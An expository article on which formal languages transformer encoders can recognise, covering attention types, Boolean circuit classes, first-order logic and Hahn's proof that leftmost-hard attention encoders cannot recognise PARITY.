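# Which formal languages transformer encoders can recognise, and what the answer says about the limits of neural networks

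## How a transformer encoder decides whether a string belongs to a language

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols using attention, an operation that lets each position collect information from other positions. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and essentially every large language model now in use relies on it. Transformers that write text are decoders, which produce one symbol at a time. A transformer encoder instead reads a whole string in one pass and outputs one answer. When the answer is yes or no, the encoder divides all possible strings into those it accepts and those it rejects.

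A formal language is a set of strings, and since the 1950s computer scientists have worked out what kinds of machine different languages require. Their theory lets us ask exactly which languages a transformer encoder can recognise, meaning that some encoder gives the right answer on every string, however long. Researchers have been answering this question with proofs since 2019, and some of the proofs show that certain encoders cannot do tasks as simple as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

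### Formal languages and four test cases

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1} or {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is any set of strings over one alphabet, usually infinite. An encoder recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string, however long the strings are. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) expresses this as a function $o$ from strings to {0, 1}, with $o(w) = 1$ for every $w$ in the language and $o(w) = 0$ for every $w$ outside it. An encoder that accepts every string therefore recognises only the language of all strings.

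The Chomsky hierarchy, the usual ranking of languages, orders them by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Finite automata recognise the regular languages, which are at the bottom. A finite automaton reads the string once from left to right and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in. The context-free languages, one level up, include all the regular languages. They are generated by rewriting rules such as S → (S)S, in which a symbol expands into a pattern that may contain the same symbol again. Recognising them generally takes memory that grows with the string.

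Four languages recur throughout the research on transformers:

| Language | Strings in it | Accepted | Rejected | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a\*b\* | any number of a's, then any number of b's | aabbb | aba | regular |
| PARITY | bit strings with an odd number of 1s | 10110 | 1001 | regular |
| MAJORITY | bit strings with more 1s than 0s | 11010 | 1100 | context-free, not regular |
| DYCK-k | correctly nested brackets of k types (here k = 2) | ([])() | ([)] | context-free, not regular |

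A finite automaton can recognise PARITY with two states, since it only has to switch state at each 1. No finite automaton can recognise DYCK-1, the language of balanced strings with a single type of bracket. Suppose an automaton has m states, and run it on strings of 1 to m + 1 opening brackets. At least two of these strings, say those with three and seven brackets, leave it in the same state. If three closing brackets follow, it accepts both strings or rejects both, although only the first is balanced. The language becomes regular if brackets may nest only to some fixed depth.

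These small languages represent larger families. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, chose PARITY partly because evaluating nested negations ("it is not true that it is not true that ...") requires checking whether the number of negations is even or odd. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1963 that every context-free language can be obtained by intersecting a Dyck language with a regular language and then replacing symbols.

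Definitions vary slightly between papers. The table follows the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023). Hahn defines PARITY as the strings with an even number of 1s rather than an odd number, as do Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, who also include ties in MAJORITY. These differences matter little, because swapping accept and reject converts one version of PARITY into the other, and also swapping 0 and 1 does the same for MAJORITY.

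### From symbols to a verdict

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation in four stages. Each position in the input string $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ has a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is usually the same for every input.

The input layer gives position $i$ a vector for its symbol plus a vector for its place in the string, the position encoding:

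$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

Attention comes next. Three matrices turn each vector into a query $q_i = W^Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W^K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W^V x_i$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ measures how well the key at $j$ fits the query at $i$. A weighting function $S$ converts the row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values:

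$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{key}}}, \qquad (\alpha_{i,1}, \dots, \alpha_{i,n}) = S(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,n}), \qquad c_i = x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{key}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Because the sum includes the old vector $x_i$, a layer can add to the information at a position without overwriting it. Real networks run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and add their results. They also multiply the weighted sum by another matrix. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) omits this matrix because it adds no expressive power.

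A feed-forward network then works on each position separately:

$$x_i' = c_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 c_i + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A feed-forward layer doesn't move information between positions, but it can combine what attention has brought in. Yang and colleagues show how a single such layer can compute any true-or-false function of $m$ bits exactly, with one hidden unit for each of the $2^m$ possible inputs.

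Attention and the feed-forward network together form one layer, and the encoder has a fixed number of layers. After the last one, the output stage takes the vector at one chosen position, usually the final one, and computes

$$p = \sigma(u \cdot x_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

with a learned vector $u$ and number $b$. The encoder accepts if $p \ge 1/2$, that is, if $u \cdot x_n + b$ is at least zero. Some authors add a special symbol to the front of the string and take the verdict there, as is common with BERT, a widely used encoder.

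An encoder applies the same weight matrices at every position, so it can process a string of any length. A finite automaton also has a fixed description and reads input of any length, but it takes one step per symbol. An encoder with four layers performs four rounds of attention whether the string has ten symbols or ten million.

### Three kinds of attention

The weighting function $S$ accounts for more of the differences between theorems than any other part. Suppose a position's scores are (2, 5, 5, 1) and the values at those four positions are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The softmax function, which practical networks use, gives position $j$ the weight $e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, so every position gets some positive weight and the weighted sum of the values is about 0.51. Theorists also study two idealised versions. Leftmost-hard attention puts all the weight on the first position with the highest score,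 which gives 0 here. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions that share the highest score, which gives 1/2.

| Attention | Weights for scores (2, 5, 5, 1) | Weighted sum of values (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| softmax | 0.024, 0.484, 0.484, 0.009 | 0.508 |
| leftmost-hard | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| average-hard | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |

When several positions tie for the highest attention score, leftmost-hard attention returns only the value at the leftmost one. Average-hard attention averages the values at all the tied positions. If those values are 0s and 1s, the average is the proportion of 1s, which is a form of counting. Papers often call leftmost-hard attention "unique hard attention" (UHAT) and average-hard attention "saturated attention" or AHAT.

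Hard attention makes proofs easier, and it has some basis in practice. Hahn cites studies of trained networks in which attention often concentrates on one or a few positions. Multiplying all the scores by a large factor also brings softmax closer to average-hard attention. For example, tripling the scores above cuts the weight on the first position from 0.024 to about 0.00006. The two 5s still share their weight equally, however large the factor. To imitate leftmost-hard attention, a network has to break the tie, for example by adding a small bonus to the scores that shrinks from left to right.

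Softmax attention approximates hard attention less closely as the string grows. If one position scores 3 points above all the others, softmax gives it half of the weight when there are 20 others, but only 9 per cent when there are 200. Yang and colleagues quote a bound for the case where a single position leads by a gap $\gamma$: in a string of length $n$, the softmax weights and the hard weights differ by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. To keep this bound small for every $n$, the gap has to grow roughly as fast as the logarithm of the length.

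### Masking, and how an encoder differs from a decoder

A mask restricts where a position can attend by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the weighting. Under future masking, position $i$ attends only to positions $j \le i$, and under past masking only to positions $j \ge i$. The strict versions also exclude position $i$ itself. For example, if position 2 has the row of scores (2, 5, 5, 1), future masking leaves (2, 5) and strict future masking leaves only the 2.

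A decoder is a transformer with future masking that outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. A program picks a symbol, appends it to the string and runs the network again. The same masked network can instead read the string once and give a single yes-or-no answer at the last position, and it then recognises a language in the sense defined above. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) treats masked networks this way, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) counts a stack of encoder layers as an encoder-only transformer with or without masks. The theory can therefore include masked networks used this way alongside unmasked encoders.

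Kolaitis and Sengupta report that unmasked encoders recognise strictly more languages than masked decoders that generate no intermediate symbols. They also note that practice has shifted from encoders such as BERT to decoders such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so results about masked recognisers are closer to the models most people use. A decoder that can generate intermediate symbols before it answers is much more powerful than one that can't.

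### An encoder worked by hand

An encoder with one layer and vectors of three numbers can recognise the strings over {a, b} that contain at least one a. It uses the same idea as an encoder Hahn sketches for a similar language, the bit strings without any 0. In Hahn's encoder, one head attends to a 0 if there is one, and the network then rejects the string.

Let the vector for a be (1, 1, 0) and the vector for b be (0, 1, 0), with no position encoding. The first number marks an a, the second is always 1, and the third will hold the result. The query is the second number, so it always equals 1, and the key is the first number. The score of position $j$ is therefore 1 if it holds an a and 0 if it holds a b. The value copies the first number into the third place. All feed-forward weights are zero, and the encoder accepts if the third number at the last position is greater than 1/2.

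On bab the scores are (0, 1, 0). Leftmost-hard attention selects position 2 and returns its value, 1. Since 1 − 1/2 is positive, the encoder accepts. On bbb all three scores are 0, so attention selects position 1, whose value is 0, and the encoder rejects. On baab positions 2 and 3 tie with a score of 1. Attention selects position 2, whose value is 1, and the encoder accepts. The same argument holds for strings of any length, so these few weights recognise the whole language. Average-hard attention gives the same results because tied positions always hold the same value.

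With softmax, this encoder fails on strings as short as four symbols. In a string of length $n$ with a single a, the a receives weight $e/(e + n - 1)$, which is 0.58 for three symbols but 0.48 for four, so the encoder wrongly rejects bbba. One repair is to lower the threshold from 1/2 to 0, so that the encoder accepts whenever the third number is strictly positive. With exact arithmetic this works at every length, but for a lone a among a million symbols the third number is about 0.0000027, and a computer with fixed precision will round it to zero once the string is long enough. Another repair is to multiply the scores by something larger than $\ln(n-1)$, which keeps the threshold at 1/2 but makes the encoder's parameters depend on the length of the string.

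### Lower bounds, upper bounds and training

The hand-built encoder establishes a small lower bound: encoders with leftmost-hard attention can recognise at least this language. Writing down the weights of one network is enough to prove a lower bound, but the proof of an upper bound has to cover every network of a given kind. Hao and colleagues proved that every language recognised by an encoder with leftmost-hard attention lies in AC0, a class defined using Boolean circuits of constant depth. PARITY lies outside AC0, so no such encoder can recognise it. Being in AC0 doesn't guarantee that a language can be recognised, and Barceló and colleagues have since found some languages in the class that no leftmost-hard encoder recognises. When a lower and an upper bound match, they describe exactly which languages a kind of network can recognise.

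Both kinds of bound concern expressivity, which is whether suitable weights exist. Whether training on examples finds those weights is a separate question, called trainability. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built by hand a transformer with softmax attention that recognises PARITY with perfect accuracy. But the small transformers that Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained on PARITY for *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* could not fit even their training examples. The same study also trained networks to detect whether a symbol occurs, which is the task of the hand-built encoder described earlier, and those trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols still succeeded at 256.

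If no weights let an encoder recognise a language, no training procedure can find them, so an upper bound for one kind of encoder also limits which languages a trained encoder of that kind can recognise at all input lengths. A lower bound shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A failed training run does not show that the weights don't exist.

### Why the strings have no maximum length

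The theory considers strings of unlimited length, even though every real model has a maximum input length, because a length limit would make every language finite. Every finite language is regular, since an automaton can have a state for every string that could occur, and a large enough network can store the answers in a table. PARITY, MAJORITY and DYCK-k would then all fall into the same class, and the theory would no longer reflect the differences in their structure.

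Such a table is also impractical, because there are about $10^{15}$ bit strings of length 50. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers failed to learn PARITY on lengths from 2 to 50. The maximum input length also keeps growing. Strobl and colleagues give 128,000 symbols for GPT-4 Turbo, and two years later Yang and colleagues wrote of sequences in the millions. The objection still has some force, because a theorem that an encoder fails on some sufficiently long string does not by itself establish how long the string is, and it may be longer than any input the model will ever receive.

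### The choices on which results depend

Papers that seem to contradict each other are often about different networks. Differences in attention type and masking explain much of the apparent disagreement, and four other choices can also change which languages an encoder can recognise.

Position encoding affects which languages an encoder can recognise. Without it, an unmasked encoder with softmax or average-hard attention cannot tell abb from bab. Both strings have a b at the last position and the same symbols elsewhere, so the weighted sums are identical and the encoder accepts both or rejects both, although only abb belongs to a\*b\*. Theorists have used $i/n$, $(-1)^i$, the sine and cosine waves of the original transformer, and arbitrary functions of $i$ and $n$. An encoding such as $(-1)^i$ directly marks each position as odd or even.

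Precision is the number of bits the network keeps for each number. With unlimited precision, a single number can hold an entire string in its digits, which no real computer can do. With a fixed number of bits, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long enough string gives each position a weight that rounds to zero. Many papers therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length $n$. This is about as many bits as it takes to write down a position, or 17 for a string of 128,000 symbols.

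Most transformers apply layer normalisation around each attention and feed-forward operation. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{variance} + \varepsilon}$, then applies a learned scaling and shift. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the division turns (0.0001, −0.0001) into (1, −1), so the network can magnify an arbitrarily small difference to full size. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the result is only about (0.03, −0.03). Some proofs rely on $\varepsilon = 0$, but every implementation known to Strobl and colleagues uses a positive value.

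Finally, some constructions let the weights, or even the width $d$, depend on the input length $n$. Such a result describes a series of networks, one for each maximum length, and each would have to be trained separately. Position encodings that depend on $n$ are more common and seem milder, but without limits they too can contain the answer. An encoding that may be any function of $n$ can include a number that is 1 exactly when $n$ is in a given set, even a set that no computer program can decide. The encoder can then recognise the strings of 1s whose length is in that set by copying the number to its output. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer constructions in which a program can compute the weights and encodings for strings of up to $N$ symbols in time polynomial in $\log N$.

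## Why circuits and logic fit transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy has two levels above the context-free languages. Context-sensitive languages can be recognised with memory roughly proportional to the length of the string, and the top level holds every language whose strings some Turing machine, a general model of a computer, will eventually accept. Each level contains those below it, but the languages that a given kind of transformer encoder can recognise don't fill the hierarchy up to any one level. Encoders can recognise some languages that are not context-free, and they appear unable to recognise some that are regular.

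### Too high for a grammar, easy for an encoder

SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 is the set of strings of round and square brackets in which each type balances when the other is ignored. It contains ([)], which DYCK-2 excludes because the pairs cross. SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 is not context-free because it allows this crossing. Restricting a context-free language to a regular pattern always leaves a context-free language. If the pattern is opening round brackets, then opening square, closing round and closing square brackets, the strings left in SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 are exactly those with as many opening as closing brackets of each type. No context-free grammar can generate exactly these strings, because it cannot match both pairs of counts when they cross.

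Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, nevertheless built a small transformer for it, with softmax attention, future masking and no position encoding. An opening round bracket gets the vector (1, −1, 0, 0) and a closing one gets (−1, 1, 0, 0). Square brackets use the last two places in the same way. All keys are zero, so all scores are equal and position $i$ receives the plain average of the vectors at positions 1 to $i$. Its first number is then

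$$\frac{\text{opening round brackets so far} - \text{closing round brackets so far}}{i}$$

and its second number is the negative of this. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The string belongs to the language if the second and fourth numbers are zero at every position, which means that no bracket closes before it opens, and all four are zero at the last position. One more layer checks both conditions.

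On `([)]`, the first number is 1, 1/2, 0, 0 at the four positions and the third is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0, so the network accepts. On `())(`, the second number is 1/3 at position 3, so the network rejects. At position $i$, the network has to distinguish numbers as small as $1/i$ from zero, so with $r$ bits of precision the construction works up to lengths exponential in $r$.

Encoders probably cannot recognise W(S5), even though it is a regular language and so belongs to the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy. Its strings are sequences of rearrangements of five objects that together put every object back in its place. A finite automaton needs 120 states to recognise it, one for each possible arrangement.

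### Few stages, many positions

Kolaitis and Sengupta attribute the mismatch to how a transformer computes. It processes all positions in parallel in a fixed number of stages, whereas the Chomsky hierarchy ranks grammars and automata, which suit models that update a state after each symbol, such as recurrent neural networks. The hierarchy ranks languages by how much memory a machine needs to recognise them, and the machine can take at least one step per symbol. An encoder keeps a vector at every position, so its total memory grows with the string, but the number of stages stays the same.

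An encoder can count brackets in a fixed number of attention rounds because one round can average over the whole string. Applying a long series of rearrangements in order seems to need more rounds as the string grows. A theory of encoders therefore needs a measure of parallel time, and the depth of a Boolean circuit provides one.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. It takes $n$ bits as input, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the values that feed into it, and one gate gives the output. If the alphabet has more than two symbols, each symbol is encoded as a fixed-length string of bits. Strobl and colleagues define a circuit's size as the total number of inputs and gates, and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A gate's fan-in is the number of values that feed into it. Gates at the same depth can be evaluated at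 the same time, so depth measures parallel time.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language requires a circuit family, with one circuit $C_n$ for each input length $n$. Size and depth are then functions of $n$.

A constant-depth circuit can recognise a\*b\*, with a encoded as 0 and b as 1. A string is outside the language exactly when it contains ba. For each pair of neighbouring bits, a NOT gate flips the right-hand bit and an AND gate combines the result with the left-hand bit, giving 1 only if the pair is ba. An OR gate combines all $n-1$ results, and a final NOT gate inverts its output, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the string is in the language. On aba, or 010, the second pair is ba, so the OR gate gives 1 and the circuit outputs 0. The circuit has depth 4 and, counting the inputs, size $3n$ for every $n \ge 2$.

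The depth stays at 4 only because the OR gate can take any number of inputs, a property called unbounded fan-in. If gates could take only two inputs, the circuit would need a tree of OR gates instead, which would be 20 gates deep for a string of a million symbols. Unbounded fan-in is a natural assumption for transformers, since an attention head also combines information from all $n$ positions in one operation.

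### AC0, ACC0, TC0 and NC1

Four classes of circuit family recur in the theorems on encoders. All of them allow size to grow as some polynomial in $n$.

| Class | Gates | Fan-in | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT | unbounded | constant |
| ACC0 | the same, plus gates that output 1 if the sum of their inputs is divisible by a fixed number m | unbounded | constant |
| TC0 | AND, OR, NOT, plus MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1 | unbounded | constant |
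| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT | two | proportional to log n |

The circuit for a\*b\* puts that language in AC0. PARITY is not in AC0, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser and, independently, Ajtai proved in the early 1980s; *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026) credits both. Furst, Saxe and Sipser fixed most of the inputs at random. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one input is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 as soon as one input is 1, so most large gates become constant. PARITY doesn't simplify in this way, because flipping any remaining input still flips the answer. Håstad later showed that circuits of depth $d$ for PARITY must grow in size at least as fast as $\exp(c\,n^{1/(d-1)})$, where $c > 0$ depends only on $d$. Osaki and Mori (2026) restate this bound in *Low-Degree Torus Approximations of the AND Function and ACC^0 Circuits*. Extra layers reduce the required size, but at any fixed depth it still grows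 faster than every polynomial.

PARITY is in ACC0 because a circuit can compute it with a gate that tests divisibility by 2, followed by a NOT. MAJORITY gates can also compute PARITY. Adding constant inputs to a MAJORITY gate changes its threshold. For example, with five inputs and an extra constant 1, at least half of the six are 1 exactly when at least two of the five are. A circuit can therefore test "at least $k$ ones" for every $k$ in parallel, combine "at least $k$" with "not at least $k+1$" to get "exactly $k$", and take the OR over all odd $k$. This computes PARITY in constant depth with a number of gates proportional to $n$. Taking the OR over multiples of $m$ instead gives a test for divisibility by $m$, so ACC0 is contained in TC0. Since PARITY is outside AC0, MAJORITY must be too, because an AC0 circuit for MAJORITY would give one for PARITY.

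The known inclusions are

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{ACC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1$$

Only the leftmost inclusion is known to be strict. Razborov and Smolensky proved that MAJORITY needs circuits of exponential size when the divisibility gates test for a single prime. Osaki and Mori list the question as open for a modulus with two different prime factors, such as 6, so MAJORITY might still lie in ACC0.

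Whether TC0 is smaller than NC1 matters more for transformers, because encoders with realistic precision fit inside TC0. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but this is unproven, and a claim such as "W(S5) is beyond encoders" depends on it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that a closely related problem is hard for constant-depth threshold circuits. Recent progress on other lower bounds doesn't settle the question. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials by the circuits of additions and multiplications that compute them. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far, but added that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

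### Where the regular languages fall

Every regular language lies in NC1. In a finite automaton, each symbol corresponds to a table listing the next state for each current state. A small circuit can merge the tables of two neighbouring symbols into one table for the pair, and all pairs can merge at once. The next round merges the pairs into groups of four, and after about $\log_2 n$ rounds a single table describes the whole string of $n$ symbols. A million symbols take 20 rounds, instead of the million steps needed to read them one at a time.

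An encoder has a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the length of the string, so it needs a faster method, and only some regular languages are known to have one. Circuit size is not the obstacle. Göller and Manuel (2026) proved in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* that when depth is unrestricted, the smallest circuits for a regular language have a constant, roughly logarithmic or linear number of gates. PARITY needs only linearly many gates if depth can grow with the string, but more than polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates if depth is fixed. Göller and Manuel also note that if TC0 and NC1 differ, some regular language is in NC1 but not in TC0.

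| Language | Chomsky hierarchy | Circuit classes |
|---|---|---|
| a\*b\* | regular | in AC0 |
| PARITY | regular | in ACC0, not in AC0 |
| W(S5) | regular | in NC1, not in TC0 unless TC0 = NC1 |
| MAJORITY, DYCK-k | context-free | in TC0, not in AC0 |
| SHUFFLE-DYCK-2 | not context-free | in TC0, not in AC0 |

### First-order logic on strings

Logic offers another way to define a language: write a formula, and take all the strings that make it true. In first-order logic on strings, or FO, the variables stand for positions. The basic statements are $Q_a(x)$, "position $x$ holds an a", together with $x = y$ and $x < y$. Formulas combine these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and with the quantifiers ∀, "for every position", and ∃, "for some position". The language a\*b\* has the formula

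$$\forall x\, \forall y\; \big( (Q_a(x) \wedge Q_b(y)) \rightarrow x < y \big)$$

The formula is true when every a comes before every b. The string aba has an a at positions 1 and 3 and a b at position 2. Setting $x = 3$ and $y = 2$ makes the formula false, because 3 is not less than 2.

McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that FO defines exactly the star-free languages, which a regular expression can describe using union, concatenation and complement but not the star (unlimited repetition). A language written with a star can still be star-free if it has another description without one. Bhattamishra and colleagues give the example of (ab)\*, which can also be described as the empty string and the strings that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. Neither (aa)\*, the strings of a's of even length, nor PARITY is star-free.

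Linear temporal logic (LTL) drops the variables. Each formula is true or false at each position, and the operators **since** and **until** connect a position with earlier or later ones. "$\varphi$ **since** $\psi$" holds at a position if $\psi$ held at some earlier position and $\varphi$ has held at every position in between, so "true **since** $Q_b$" means there was a b earlier. If $V$ abbreviates "$Q_a$ and (true **since** $Q_b$)", a string is in a\*b\* when neither $V$ nor "true **since** $V$" holds at its last position. Kamp proved in 1968 that LTL and FO define the same languages. LTL is often closer to a transformer, because each subformula has a value at every position, just as each layer of an encoder produces a vector at every position.

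### Adding arithmetic and counting

FO becomes stronger with additional predicates about positions, which authors list in square brackets. The predicate $\mathrm{MOD}_m^r(x)$ is true if $x$ leaves remainder $r$ on division by $m$. With it, FO[MOD] can define the strings of even length, by requiring the last position to be even:

$$\exists x\; \big( \mathrm{MOD}_2^0(x) \wedge \neg \exists y\; x < y \big)$$

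BIT(x, y) is true if bit $y$ of the number $x$ is 1. This predicate is enough to express addition and multiplication of positions. Mon is the set of all predicates on a single position, and ARB is the set of all predicates on any number of positions. Mon predicates resemble position encodings, which also attach information to one position at a time.

None of these predicates depends on the symbols in the string. Counting symbols requires new quantifiers. In FOC, the counting quantifier $\exists^{=x} y\, \varphi$ means that exactly $x$ positions $y$ satisfy $\varphi$. PARITY then becomes "the number of 1s is some odd $x$":

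$$\exists x\; \big( \mathrm{MOD}_2^1(x) \wedge \exists^{=x} y\; Q_1(y) \big)$$

FOM has the majority quantifier $\mathsf{M}x\,\varphi$, which is true if at least half of the positions satisfy $\varphi$. The formula $\neg\,\mathsf{M}x\, Q_0(x)$ defines MAJORITY, because a string has more 1s than 0s when fewer than half of its symbols are 0s.

### From formulas to circuits

For a fixed length, a formula translates into a circuit. Each ∀ becomes an AND gate with one input for each position, each ∃ becomes an OR gate, and each majority quantifier M becomes a MAJORITY gate. The two quantifiers of the a\*b\* formula yield one small subcircuit for each of the $n^2$ pairs of positions. Comparisons such as $x < y$ become constants because their values don't depend on the input string. A formula with $q$ quantifiers gives a circuit of constant depth with about $n^q$ parts. FO formulas with any predicates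 about positions therefore define languages in AC0, and adding majority quantifiers gives languages in TC0.

FO[ARB] defines exactly the languages of AC0, and FOM[ARB] exactly those of TC0, if the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. Such circuit families are called non-uniform. For any set of lengths, a non-uniform family can recognise the strings of 1s with those lengths. The circuit $C_n$ is the AND of all its inputs if $n$ is in the set, and always outputs 0 otherwise. If the set is undecidable, no program can produce the right circuit for every length. Strobl and colleagues use this example to show that a non-uniform family of tiny circuits can recognise a language that no computer program can decide.

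Uniformity rules this out by requiring a simple procedure that describes $C_n$ when given $n$. Under the strict version, DLOGTIME-uniformity, a machine must determine a given gate's type and whether it feeds into another gate in time proportional to the logarithm of $n$. A looser version, L-uniformity, instead limits the machine to logarithmic memory. The a\*b\* circuits meet the strict condition because their wiring can be computed by simple arithmetic on the gate numbers.

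DLOGTIME-uniform AC0 equals FO[BIT], and DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 equals FOM[BIT]. BIT gives a formula the arithmetic it needs to describe the wiring of a uniform circuit. Circuits make an encoder's fixed depth easy to see, while Strobl and colleagues point out that a logic is easier to adjust to match a class of encoders exactly, for instance by removing a quantifier or restricting the predicates.

### What uniformity means for position encodings

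An encoding that marks an undecidable set of lengths, like the one in the previous section, brings the same non-uniformity into an encoder whose weights never change. The problem is how hard the encoding is to compute, so forbidding encodings that depend on $n$ would not remove it. The last position of a string of length $n$ is position $n$, so an encoding that depends only on $i$ can mark the same set. The encoding $i/n$ depends on $n$ but does no harm, because a program can compute it easily.

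A theorem that encoders with arbitrary position encodings recognise some large class of languages may thus depend partly on encodings that nobody could implement. But generous assumptions make impossibility results stronger. For example, leftmost-hard encoders cannot recognise PARITY with any position encoding, computable or not, because PARITY lies outside even non-uniform AC0.

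## Encoders that attend to one position at a time

Hahn proved in 2019 that encoders with leftmost-hard attention and no masking cannot recognise PARITY or DYCK-1, three years before Hao and colleagues showed that all such encoders recognise only languages in AC0. Each head reads only one position, but the position it selects can depend on the whole string. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that Hahn's result therefore does not follow simply from the fact that membership in PARITY depends on every bit. For example, the hand-built encoder for "contains at least one a" has a single head, yet changing any one symbol of bbbb to a changes its output.

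### Locking two heads on eight bits

A restriction fixes some of the input symbols and leaves the rest free. Hahn fixes a few symbols so that every head attends to them, whatever the free symbols are. Flipping a free bit then changes the correct answer for PARITY but not the encoder's output.

Take an encoder with one layer, two heads and an input of eight bits, with the verdict read at position 8. Only the heads at position 8 matter, because no later layer uses what the other positions collect. Fix bit 8 to 0. The queries at position 8 are now constant, so the score of position $j$ depends only on $j$ and the bit there. Suppose the possible scores are these:

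| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, if the bit is 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Head 1, if the bit is 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | – |
| Head 2, if the bit is 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Head 2, if the bit is 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | – |

Head 1's highest possible score is 9, which only a 1 at position 3 can give, so we fix bit 3 to 1. Head 1 then attends to position 3 whatever the other bits are. Head 2 would give a score of 9 to a 0 at position 3, but that position now holds a 1, which scores 0. The highest score still possible for head 2 is 8, from a 0 at position 6, so we fix bit 6 to 0.

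Every remaining string has the form ??1??0?0. On all 32 of them, head 1 selects position 3 and head 2 selects position 6. The vectors at those positions are the same in every string, so the encoder gives the same answer for all 32. Half of the strings, such as 00100000, have an odd number of 1s and belong to PARITY, while the rest, such as 10100000, do not, so the encoder is right on exactly 16.

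The argument works for any scores and any feed-forward network. If two positions tie for the highest possible score, we choose the leftmost. We fix at most one bit for each head and one more at the last position, so an encoder with one layer and $H$ heads fails on PARITY at every length of at least $H + 2$.

The same method does not rule out an encoder for "contains at least one a", because fixing a single a already puts the string in the language. Hahn gives another example, the strings $a^m b^m$, where a single a in the second half puts the string outside the language. Locking the heads refutes an encoder only when fixing a small share of the symbols cannot settle whether the string is in the language.

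### Repeating the argument through deeper layers

With two layers, the trick seems to require fixing too many bits. A second-layer head can select the vector at any position, and each vector contains whatever information the first layer moved there. All $nH$ first-layer heads therefore matter, and fixing one bit for each would leave no bits of the string free.

Hahn requires only that a head choose among a bounded number of positions, with the same bound for every $n$, rather than be locked to one. For a given head and a given bit at its own position, we can rank the positions by the highest score each could reach and take the top $k$. If any of these $k$ positions holds its highest-scoring bit, the head cannot select anything ranked below that position.

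Some positions may be in the top $k$ of very many heads, and fixing one of those serves many heads at once. When no such popular positions remain, fix each remaining bit with a small probability $q$, choosing 0 or 1 at random. Each of a head's $k$ positions gets its best bit with probability $q/2$, so the chance that none of them does is

$$(1 - q/2)^k$$

For $q = 0.1$ and $k = 200$ this is about 0.000035. A long string has so many heads that some would still fail. But by the Lovász Local Lemma, if each of many bad events is unlikely enough and depends on only a few of the others, there is a positive chance that none happens. Here a head's chance of failure shrinks exponentially in $k$, while the number of heads with which it shares input bits grows only as $k^2$. So for a large enough $k$, some restriction works for all heads at once, at every string length.

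Each first-layer vector then depends on at most $2kH + 1$ bits. The argument repeats with these vectors as the input to an encoder with one fewer layer. To keep 90 per cent of the bits free in a four-layer encoder, each round can fix about 2.6 per cent of the bits that are still free. After the last round, the output depends on at most $c$ bits, where $c$ does not grow with $n$. In a long enough string, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the encoder gets PARITY wrong on one of the two strings.

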